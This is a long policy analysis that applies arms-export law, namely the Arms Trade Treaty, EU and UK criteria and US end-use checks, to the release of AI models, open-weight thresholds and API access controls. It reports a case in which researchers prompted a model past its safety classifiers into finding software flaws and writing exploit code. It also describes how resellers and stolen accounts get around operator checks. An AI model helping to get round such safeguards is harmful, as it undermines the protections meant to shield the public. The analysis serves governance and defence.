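An estimate of how much harm a release would add does not settle whether that harm is acceptable. Governments that license arms exports face the same problem, and the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014 with more than 110 member states, sets out steps for handling it. Officials first check whether the treaty bans the transfer. If it doesn't, they assess the harm the weapons could do and their contribution to peace and security, look for ways to reduce the danger, and then decide whether to allow the transfer.

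### Article 6 and what a state "knows"

Article 6 bans a state from authorising a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or violate its other treaty obligations, such as a ban on anti-personnel mines. Under Article 6(3), the state must also refuse if it "has knowledge at the time of authorization" that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. These bans cover imports, transit and brokering as well as exports. If one applies, officials must stop the transfer, whatever good it might do.

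States disagree about what counts as knowledge. Control Arms (2026), a coalition that campaigned for the treaty, notes that in law the word can cover anything from full awareness, through wilful blindness and recklessness, to negligence. According to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024), most treaty members that answered a questionnaire count reliable information available when they decided as knowledge, and some accept a duty to look for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would include whatever a state can normally be expected to know, and would require refusal if the state has substantial grounds to believe that the crimes would follow. Other participants insisted on actual knowledge as a minimum.

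Suppose a UN inquiry has published evidence that an army is massacring villagers, but the exporting state's officials have not read it. The state knows about the massacres on the ICRC's view, because its officials could easily have read the report, but it may not know on the narrower view. The narrower view is hard to defend in cases of genocide, because the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that a state can breach its duty to prevent genocide if it should normally have been aware of a serious danger.

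An AI developer would also gain less from ignorance under the ICRC's approach than under the doctrine of wilful blindness. If a developer skipped a standard test of whether its model helps with pathogens merely because it was busy, the ICRC's approach would arguably count the result against it, because the developer could easily have obtained it. But Article 6(3) is about what somebody would do with a particular shipment, so it does little to show that a developer knew of a crime by an unidentified downloader.

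### The Article 7 assessment

If an export passes Article 6, Article 7 requires officials to assess whether the arms "would contribute to or undermine peace and security". They must also assess whether anyone could use the arms to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or transnational organised crime. Casey-Maslen, Clapham and colleagues (2016), in *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment*, point out that "would" requires a high probability but "could" does not. Officials therefore cannot rely on a hope that weapons will bring stability, but they must examine even a mere potential for misuse. The contribution to peace and security must also come from the particular weapons being exported, so a small shipment of ammunition is hard to justify on this ground.

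Weapons can facilitate a violation without killing anyone, for example when soldiers use rifles to round up people whom others later execute. The amount of help that counts as facilitation is very important for language models, which often help a little with many crimes. Casey-Maslen and colleagues borrow from the law on state complicity and conclude that the arms must contribute significantly to the illegal act. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty* (2019) takes "facilitate" to mean making the violation easier. It objects that complicity law assigns fault for past acts, whereas Article 7 aims to prevent future ones.

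On the clinic's reading, a model facilitates fraud if it corrects the spelling in a fraudster's letter. This reading suits an assessment made before release, as long as trivial help counts for little in the decision. The clinic's objection also applies in reverse, because a developer could fail such an assessment without being anyone's accomplice.

Officials must then consider how to reduce the risks they have found. The buyer might sign a certificate promising not to re-export the weapons, or the exporter might inspect them after delivery, help to guard the stockpile or train the buyer's soldiers in the laws of war. Casey-Maslen and colleagues advise caution in relying on such measures because training, for example, may change an army's behaviour only long after the weapons arrive. A developer that publishes a model's weights should be stricter still, counting only safeguards that work on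 the day of release and are hard for users to remove.

### Three readings of "overriding"

If an "overriding risk" of any of these harms remains, the state must refuse the export. The term has no established meaning in international law. During the negotiations, several states tried to replace "overriding" with "substantial". According to Casey-Maslen and colleagues, at least one influential state wanted to be able to arm governments under pressure, and sometimes rebels, despite a risk of misuse.

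In ordinary English, an overriding consideration matters more than any other, which suggests a comparison. On this reading, officials refuse the export if the risk of harm outweighs what the arms would contribute to peace and security. Amnesty International has described Article 7 in these terms. Casey-Maslen and colleagues tend to agree, because the treaty would not need to mention a contribution to peace if it could not affect the decision. But one of them, Andrew Clapham, has warned that such reasoning comes very close to saying that the end justifies the means.

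Other states refuse once the risk of harm reaches a certain level, whatever the benefits. New Zealand declared that it would refuse if the risk was substantial. Switzerland and Liechtenstein committed to refusing if harm was more likely than not after mitigation, and several EU states take "overriding" to mean "clear". The Harvard clinic proposes calling a risk overriding if mitigation cannot substantially reduce it, and some states also link the word to mitigation in this way. The clinic finds it hard to imagine a measure that would sufficiently reduce a clear or substantial risk of serious human rights violations, so its reading would often lead to the same refusals.

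The readings lead to different decisions when weapons might prevent a massacre. Suppose a militia defending a minority against genocide asks for rifles. Officials expect the rifles to save thousands of lives, but they also see a 45% chance that the militia's fighters will murder prisoners, which training would lower only to 40%. Assume that a risk of this size falls short of knowledge under Article 6(3).

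| Meaning of "overriding" | Who holds it | Decision on the rifles |
|---|---|---|
| The harm outweighs the benefit | Amnesty International; Casey-Maslen and colleagues lean towards it | Probably authorise |
| The risk is substantial or clear | New Zealand (substantial); several EU states (clear) | Refuse |
| Harm is more likely than not | Switzerland and Liechtenstein | May authorise, since 40% is less than half |
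| Mitigation cannot substantially reduce the risk | Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic; some states hold similar views | Refuse, since training barely helps |

If the chance were still 60% after training, Switzerland and Liechtenstein would refuse as well, and only the balancing reading could justify sending the rifles.

### "Clear risk" in the EU and the UK

*Risk Assessment in the EU* (Karczmarz, 2026) explains that EU members apply a legally binding Common Position with eight criteria for refusing arms exports. Under the second criterion, a government must refuse if there is a clear risk that the recipient might use the equipment for internal repression or serious violations of humanitarian law. The EU's guidance stresses the word "might". Officials need good evidence of a risk but do not have to show that misuse will follow.

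The British government reissued its criteria in 2021, after leaving the EU, with nearly the same test for these two harms. The main difference is that the government must refuse if it "determines" that there is a clear risk, which emphasises that the judgement belongs to ministers. The government must also consider whether the items would undermine peace and security overall, so a positive contribution can count. Beijer (2021), in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, observes that older national and regional criteria tended to list only reasons to refuse, although most governments also considered reasons to approve. He welcomes the treaty's wording because it makes this practice more visible.

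A clear-risk test does not always stop decision-makers from weighing benefits. In September 2024 the British government found a clear risk that Israel might use some British equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law, and it suspended about 30 export licences. But it still weighed the benefits of supplying parts to the international pool for F-35 fighter jets, and it exempted those parts, arguing that withholding them would endanger international peace and security. Campaigners challenged the exemption in court.

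### The likelihood and impact matrix

Under Control Arms' *Indicator checklist for compliance with ATT Arts 6 & 7*, the assessor first rates the likelihood of misuse as low, medium or high, based on the intent and capability of whoever might misuse the weapons, and then combines that likelihood with the impact of the harm to rate the overall risk. A high overall risk is overriding. A medium one is probably overriding and calls for more mitigation.

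Here is how one row of the assessment might read for the earlier example of a foreign interior ministry that wants night-vision sights, with some facts invented.

| Possible harm | Intent | Capability | Likelihood | Impact | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police kill government critics in night raids | High: the same unit killed critics last year and no officer faced trial | High: it has trained marksmen and rifles that fit the sights | High | High: unlawful killings | High, so refuse |

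If the ministry agreed to give the sights only to its coastguard and to admit inspectors, the harm might become less likely. The export might still have to be refused, because a serious enough impact can make the risk overriding even when the harm is less likely. For the crimes in Article 6(3), the assessor skips the second step because their impact is always high.

The matrix comes from a campaigning coalition and leans towards refusal. It has no column for benefits, and two of its three possible results point to refusing the export. The labels can also hide disagreement, since two officials might both write "medium" when one means a 5% chance and the other 40%.

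### What to rule out and what to weigh

A threshold based only on probability doesn't work for a model with millions of users. Somebody will almost certainly use it to commit fraud, so a developer that refused whenever harm was more likely than not could never publish a useful language model. The same rule would allow the developer to publish a model with a 5% chance of causing a pandemic. The developer therefore also has to consider how much harm the release would add.

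A developer should rule out some releases without weighing their benefits. The simplest cases are those where the law already forbids supply, for instance to a sanctioned organisation. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill to criminalise AI tools designed to make sexual images of children, and no developer should need to weigh benefits before rejecting such tools. By analogy with Article 6(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty, a developer should also refuse to publish a model if it has substantial grounds to believe that the model would give untrained people decisive help in making a weapon that could kill thousands, beyond what they can already get elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly forbids member states to help anyone, in any way, to make chemical weapons, with no exception for help that also does some good.

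A flat ban has drawbacks. Knowledge of virology is useful to vaccine researchers too, so the ban should cover only decisive help with the hardest steps in making a weapon. The ban might also require a developer to withhold a model that would have prevented more deaths than it caused. But the developer would largely be guessing at those numbers, and it usually profits from guessing in favour of release. It also cannot undo a mistaken release, though it can often deliver much of the benefit by giving vetted laboratories access instead.

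For fraud, harassment and most other crimes, it makes more sense to weigh the risks of release against the benefits. Hacking ability is the hardest to classify, because defenders need it as much as attackers do. If a model can find flaws in software, the developer can weigh the risks and benefits of that ability. But if it could break into hospitals on its own, cheaply enough for thousands of criminals to use it at once, the developer should treat publication as banned at least until defenders have had time to prepare.

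The only benefit that counts under Article 7 is a contribution to peace and security. EU governments may consider their economic interests, but these must not affect how they apply the criteria. The nearest equivalent for a model is protection against the same sort of harm, such as helping security teams find flaws before criminals do. Someone judging whether a release is wise should also count research, privacy and cheaper access, but not the developer's own profit. Just as the contribution must come from the particular weapons, the benefit must come from the particular model. For example, a hospital that already has a suitable open model gains little from another, however much it gains from open models in general.

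### Classes of threat actor

A developer that publishes weights has no named recipient to investigate, so it has to describe the kinds of people who might misuse the model and ask what each could do with it.

Tse and colleagues distinguish between ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers who can retrain a model on one machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. The model's developer should assume that even ordinary users will have a version without safeguards, because more skilled users can share one.

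*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes a more detailed method, which scores each type of misuser on six attributes. Its examples include a radicalised graduate researcher who wants to make a biological weapon and a criminal group of five that hacks for money.

| Attribute | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Runs a model independently | Builds tools and workflows around models |
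| Knowledge of the field | Some specific expertise | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organisation | Works alone | A few people with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | Access to a university laboratory | Its own purpose-built systems |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to one week |

An assessor could describe both the researcher and the criminals as moderately capable, but the model needs a different test for each. The researcher already knows the biology and mostly needs help with planning, so testers should recruit people with doctorates and give them planning tasks. The criminals know less about their targets, so testers should measure whether the model speeds up research on a target over several sessions.

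Scoring people this way is difficult. The paper describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits a lower score for AI skill than the one the paper assigns. It also describes the criminals' infrastructure as rented, but gives them a score meant for systems that a group controls itself.

The money scale has a firmer basis because it draws on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of the 40 terrorist plots studied in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. An assessor who considers only well-funded attackers would miss most terrorists.

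The six attributes describe what people can do, but the Control Arms matrix also requires an assessment of what they intend. Nobody can assess the intent of anonymous users, so the developer has to estimate how many people of each type exist and how often they will try to misuse the model. There may be thousands of small criminal groups and only a handful of biologists bent on mass murder, so the criminal groups could account for most of the expected crimes and the biologists for most of the expected deaths.

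Few developers have published anything this specific. The same paper surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe anyone. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published no such descriptions, although they cannot deny anyone access after release.

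### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is an attempt to set release thresholds specifically for open weights. It has four dimensions:

- deployment environment: where people use the model, and under what oversight
- threat source: who or what could cause harm with it
- enabling capability: what the model can do without additional safeguards
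- societal resilience: how well society can withstand and recover from the harm

A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the capability together exceed what society can absorb. There is no formula for this, and Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement.

They argue that open-weight models should count as crossing each threshold at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because people will run them without supervision and every kind of misuser can get them. They add that an assessor can test a closed model as the provider runs it, with its safeguards in place, but should test an open one after retraining it maliciously, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. As an invented example, a developer might restrict a closed model once it scored 80 on a hacking test, but decline to publish an open one that scored 60 after retraining.

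The assessor then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if others strip the safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation, and monitor the effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with mitigation | Restrict or stage the release, for example through vetted access or an API |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example on biological threats or cyber offence | Suspend the release until a new evaluation |

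The zones combine the rival readings of "overriding". The red zone begins at a fixed threshold, beyond which benefits cannot offset the risk, while the yellow zone depends on whether mitigation works. The red lines come from a companion framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to weigh the added risk of openness against its added benefit, and they accept that developers with different risk tolerances will reach different conclusions. Without numerical thresholds for open weights, two developers could put similar models in different zones and both claim to have followed the method.

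Societal resilience is also difficult to apply to a model that anyone in the world can download, because the framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society" and such a model has no single receiving society. A large bank may fix a software flaw within days, while a rural clinic may leave it unfixed for a year. A cautious developer would set its threshold based on the clinic's resilience rather than the bank's.

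Z.ai releases models of this kind, and three of the framework's eight contributors are from the company. The framework presents Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access and an API followed, and the company published the weights last. The framework does not specify which zone GLM-5.3 was in, although the model can build complete attacks unaided. Z.ai's interest in releasing such models is a good reason for someone outside the company to check which zone they belong in. But it does not discredit the proposals, and lower thresholds for open weights would restrict Z.ai more than its closed competitors.

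### A treaty for states and conventional weapons

One could object that the Arms Trade Treaty has nothing to do with AI companies, because it binds states and covers conventional weapons such as tanks, warships, missiles and small arms, with their ammunition and parts. In 2021 Beijer also counted eight of the 25 largest arms exporters outside the treaty, including the United States and Russia. Those eight accounted for 62% of recorded exports of major arms between 2016 and 2020.

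The objection is correct about the law. Article 7 does not bind developers, and following it gives them no legal protection. But the treaty can still provide a useful method if the reasons for each step also apply to models. The reasons for considering bans before benefits, and for crediting only mitigation that will work in time, seem to apply at least as strongly to a model that nobody can recall after release.

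Other features carry over less well. A government can consult its embassies and intelligence services and ask the importing state for information, while a developer mainly has its own tests and public reports. Unlike companies, governments also answer to voters for their judgement of what serves peace and security. Finally, the treaty leaves "overriding" vague. Beijer explains that this flexible wording reflects governments' wish to protect their foreign policy and interpret the text for themselves. A developer has no comparable excuse for leaving its own threshold undefined.

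### Does risk assessment legitimise exports?

Anna Stavrianakis, a scholar of the arms trade, has a more fundamental objection. In *Requiem for Risk* (2020), she argues that risk assessment has done more to help the British government justify arms exports than to restrain them. Her main example is the sale of weapons to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. Despite many reports of unlawful air strikes, the government treated uncertainty about particular strikes as a reason to keep selling. Ministers could defend the sales by pointing to the rigour of the assessment process.

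An AI developer could easily do the same. It could commission tests, find the results inconclusive and publish the weights anyway, along with a long report showing how careful it had been. Such a report might do more harm than no assessment at all if it persuaded regulators that they didn't need to do their own.

Stavrianakis's objection suggests how to tell a serious assessment from a ritual one, though it does not show that developers should release models without assessing them. The developer should write down before testing which results would stop the release, and should treat an inconclusive test for a catastrophic ability as a reason to wait. If a developer has never delayed or restricted a model, and cannot describe a plausible result that would make it do so, outsiders can reasonably regard its assessments as advertising.

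## Controlling end use when access runs through an API

Governments often approve risky exports subject to end-use controls, which are ongoing checks on who has the goods and what they do with them. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of these controls, whereas an API operator handles every request and can refuse the next one. If the operator knows enough about its customers, it could control end use more closely than any arms exporter.

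### How an arms exporter controls end use

Suppose licensing officials let a foreign interior ministry buy night-vision sights, but only for the coastguard. Before shipment, the ministry signs an end-user certificate stating which unit will use the sights and for what purpose. It normally also gives a re-export undertaking, a promise not to pass the sights on without the exporting government's consent.

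A dishonest buyer will sign a false end-use statement, so officials and the exporter also look for warning signs. The US Commerce Department's guidance mentions buyers who are reluctant to discuss what they want the goods for, orders that don't fit the buyer's business, and freight companies listed as the final destination. For example, officials and the exporter should question an order for 4,000 sights from a coastguard with six boats.

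The exporter then obtains proof of delivery, such as a signed receipt listing serial numbers. Months later, embassy staff may visit the coastguard's storeroom to count the sights. If some are missing, the exporting government can refuse the ministry's next licence, blacklist any middlemen and prosecute anyone within its jurisdiction.

### What US end-use checks find

The State Department checks commercial arms exports through a programme called Blue Lantern. It closed more than 350 cases in fiscal year 2025 and judged 27% of them unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The law firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reports that more than a third were unfavourable the year before.

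| Reason for an unfavourable result, fiscal year 2025 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 55 |
| Unreliable foreign party, or damaging information about it | 29 |
| Officials could not confirm the order or its receipt | 20 |
| Officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed | 9 |
| No secure storage | 5 |

These reasons add up to 118, but 27% of 350 is only about 95, so some cases must have had more than one problem. An unfavourable result does not prove diversion. The 27% also does not apply to arms exports in general, because the department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to help choose which transactions to check. The regional figures are even less reliable. The unfavourable rate in South and Central Asia rose from about 17% to 50%, but only about 16 of the checks begun that year were in that region.

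The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made 1,840 checks on dual-use goods in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 of them took place before licensing. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 17 for every post-shipment check. Many buyers will never meet an inspector, so BIS relies on heavy penalties to deter them and their suppliers. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for exporting chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted company.

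Certificates are weakest against front companies, which are real companies that sign willingly and then pass the goods on. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through such companies in Southeast Asia.

Checks also fail when nobody follows up on what they find. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents in which foreign governments might have broken conditions on American arms. It also found that the State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019 and could not show that it had decided whether most of the known incidents needed reporting. In a separate report on firearms, GAO warned of a conflict of interest because Commerce staff might bring business to a foreign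 distributor and later have to inspect it. An API operator has the same conflict if its sales team decides whether a large customer looks suspicious.

Better funding seems to help. In Ukraine, compliance rose after the United States expanded its monitoring and added staff, according to The Intercept (2025).

### The equivalent controls for an API

Each of the exporter's controls has a rough counterpart for an API.

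| Arms exports | API | What it catches | What it misses | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-user certificate: who | Identity check | Sanctioned people, and banned users who return under their own names | Front companies, stolen identities, a reseller's customers | Anonymity; exclusion of people without accepted documents |
| End-user certificate: purpose; re-export undertaking | Declared use, with a ban on resale | Openly forbidden uses, and later departures from the declaration | Anyone who lies convincingly | Paperwork, and disclosure of confidential projects |
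| Licence for a particular item | Tiered access to sensitive functions | Unvetted users | Dishonest vetted users, and ways around the safeguards | Delay or refusal, especially for independent researchers |
| Warning signs, delivery checks and visits | Monitoring | Suspicious requests and sudden changes in use | Harmless-looking requests, and jobs split among several accounts | Privacy, and false alarms |
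| Refusal of licences, blacklisting, prosecution | Suspension | Further misuse from a known account | New accounts, and answers already given | Loss of service when the operator makes a mistake |

The API operator's greatest advantage is in monitoring. An embassy inspector might check the sights once, after the coastguard has had time to prepare, while software can examine every request as it arrives. The operator's main disadvantage is at sign-up. It may have millions of customers, many of whom have given it little more than an email address and a payment card, and it cannot visit them all.

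Tiered access deals with this by reserving close scrutiny for the functions that need it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 was for everybody, but smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored each conversation and blocked hacking tasks. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless too, so somebody who found a small gap in the safeguards would usually still get an answer that was not dangerous.

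Vetting fewer people also raises the share of flagged people who are criminals. In the earlier example, a 99% accurate check on a million users flagged about ten criminals and 10,000 honest people. If only 5,000 people asked for the hacking functions, including all ten criminals, the same check would flag about ten criminals and 50 honest people. One flagged person in six would then be a criminal, compared with one in a thousand before. This helps little if criminals can get what they need from the unvetted version.

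### Resold access and stolen accounts

A reseller can get around an identity check without forging anything. It opens an account in its own name, passes the check and sells access to people who would have failed it. The reseller looks to the operator like one busy customer. Heavy traffic from many people is not suspicious in itself, since thousands of legitimate companies build products on somebody else's model.

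The trade in computing power has the same problem. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. The US Commerce Department had already tried to deal with remote users in a January 2026 chip rule, published in the Federal Register. Its licence conditions require the buyer to screen customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. A model operator could likewise require resellers to identify their customers, at least for sensitive functions, and to let it audit their records. Resellers would object that the operator might use the list to take their business.

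An identity check at sign-up doesn't stop someone who later steals the account. The operator can require a fresh login or a physical security key before each sensitive session, and it can watch for changes in how the account is used. If a dental practice that has used its account to write appointment reminders starts asking for code to break into routers, the operator should suspend access before contacting the practice. But a thief who steals a security firm's account and makes the kinds of request the firm usually makes could go unnoticed for a long time.

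### What the controls cost honest users

Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A law firm or a hospital may be unable to accept it. Stored conversations can also leak, and governments and litigants can demand them.

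Filters also block some harmless requests. Anthropic began with a very broad filter on biology, which let it release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a precise one, but made the model less useful to biologists than to people in unrelated fields such as history. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company later rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, to let more harmless work through.

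Identity checks exclude some people. A dissident may not dare to send a passport scan to a foreign company, and a talented student of computer security may have no employer to vouch for her. Trusted-partner schemes favour large, established organisations in friendly countries, although small hospitals and poorer governments need to protect their computers too. An operator can reduce these problems by accepting several kinds of evidence, offering an appeal and not requiring these checks for ordinary functions.

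Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that end-use controls make companies gatekeepers of strategically important technology, though their commercial incentives may conflict with the public interest. A company may be too lenient with a large customer and too quick to refuse an unprofitable one.

### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

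Soon after Anthropic released the two models, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of this, reportedly from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Commerce uses these letters to tell one company that a named export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This one required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world.

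Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The letter said that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of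 diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. The regulation fits the stated fear but hardly explains a ban on users in Canada.

Anthropic complied but objected. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It argued that these flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also argued that every company's safeguards have such gaps, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in statute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

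Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparison with other models is the right way to judge marginal risk, and on that evidence the reported bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic was testing the examples in Amazon's report, and officials might reasonably have worried about what the technique would produce on other software. Anthropic answered that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

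The government's supporters described a more serious failure. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown how to make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and considers the facts murky. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release. That account and Sacks's could both be true, because the approval came before Amazon's report.

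Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said officials had weighed the danger of letting the model spread and had not simply reacted to a phone call, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of Commerce. He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to review an is-informed letter, as they do licence applications. BIS can therefore issue the letter quickly in an emergency, but without review by the officials most likely to ask why the order covered the whole world.

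Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government had already put the company on a national security blacklist, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Treating similar models differently is hard to justify on security grounds, but it does not prove what motivated the order.

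On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back before Fable 5 because the government knew who would be using it.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it interrupted ordinary coding work more often. The company had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances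 changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The order shows that nationality can be a poor basis for controlling end use. It covered a Canadian nurse summarising a medical article, but an American criminal would have been free to use Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to distinguish users by nationality. Checking nationality is also a poor way to find a foreign spy, who can use an American front company. Even so, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, advised developers to consider whether they need controls to evaluate users' nationality.

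### Is answering a prompt from abroad an export?

The Commerce Department can require an export licence only for an export or a related transfer, and it is doubtful that using a model through an API counts as either. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

Export controls apply most easily to a model's weights, because sending them to a server in another country is much like sending a blueprint. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so the rule could apply when Anthropic gives its foreign engineers access to the weights. But ordinary users, who use the model through an API, never receive the weights.

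Access to the running model is the hardest case for the government. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export control if the user received no technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a "release" because it reveals nothing. A user who receives a recipe or a sonnet from Fable 5 learns nothing about how Anthropic built the model.

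Commerce could reply that users can learn a lot about a model by asking it enough questions. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code that programmers wrote. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation copies a model's capabilities without revealing its weights, and the capabilities may be nearly as valuable to a rival as the weights.

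The government's best argument is that a model's answers can be exports. Export regulations cover information necessary for developing or using certain controlled items, whoever writes it. If an engineer in Texas emails a foreign customer instructions for building a controlled missile part, that is an export, and it is difficult to see why it would not be one if a model wrote the instructions. But this argument applies only to answers that contain such information. To justify blocking every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not hold those answers back. Commerce did not make that case in its letter. It named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

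The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer power to require licences for remote access to controlled items. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it was still going through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law merely to remove doubt. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, suggests that the bill could affect access to AI models as well as chips.

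BIS then issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, but it concerns chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also formally deletes the Biden administration's export classification for model weights. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

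Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June order on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and no court is known to have decided the question. The better reading of the existing regulations is that an ordinary answer from a model is not an export, but an answer containing controlled technical information can be. An operator would still be unwise to rely on this reading, because Kessler warned in his House testimony that BIS can restrict a model if its developer ignores the government's voluntary process for sharing models before release.

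Whether providing API access counts as an export matters less for blame than for licensing. An operator that knowingly helps a foreign intelligence service break into a power station has assisted the attack either way.

### When an operator can say that it controls end use

An operator should be able to do four things before it makes that claim:

- identify the person or organisation behind every account that can use dangerous functions, including the customers of resellers
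- show, by testing, that other users cannot easily reach those functions
- notice when an account changes hands or purpose, soon enough to prevent serious harm
- cut off one user, one reseller or one group without shutting down the service, and recognise them if they come back

By June 2026 Anthropic had gone a long way towards the second, with thousands of hours of testing before release. It could not do the fourth for the group the government named, although it had never had much reason to sort its users by nationality. Switching everything off stops misuse, but an operator whose only remedy is to cut off hundreds of millions of people will be slow to use it, and is unlikely to do so over a small group of suspicious accounts.

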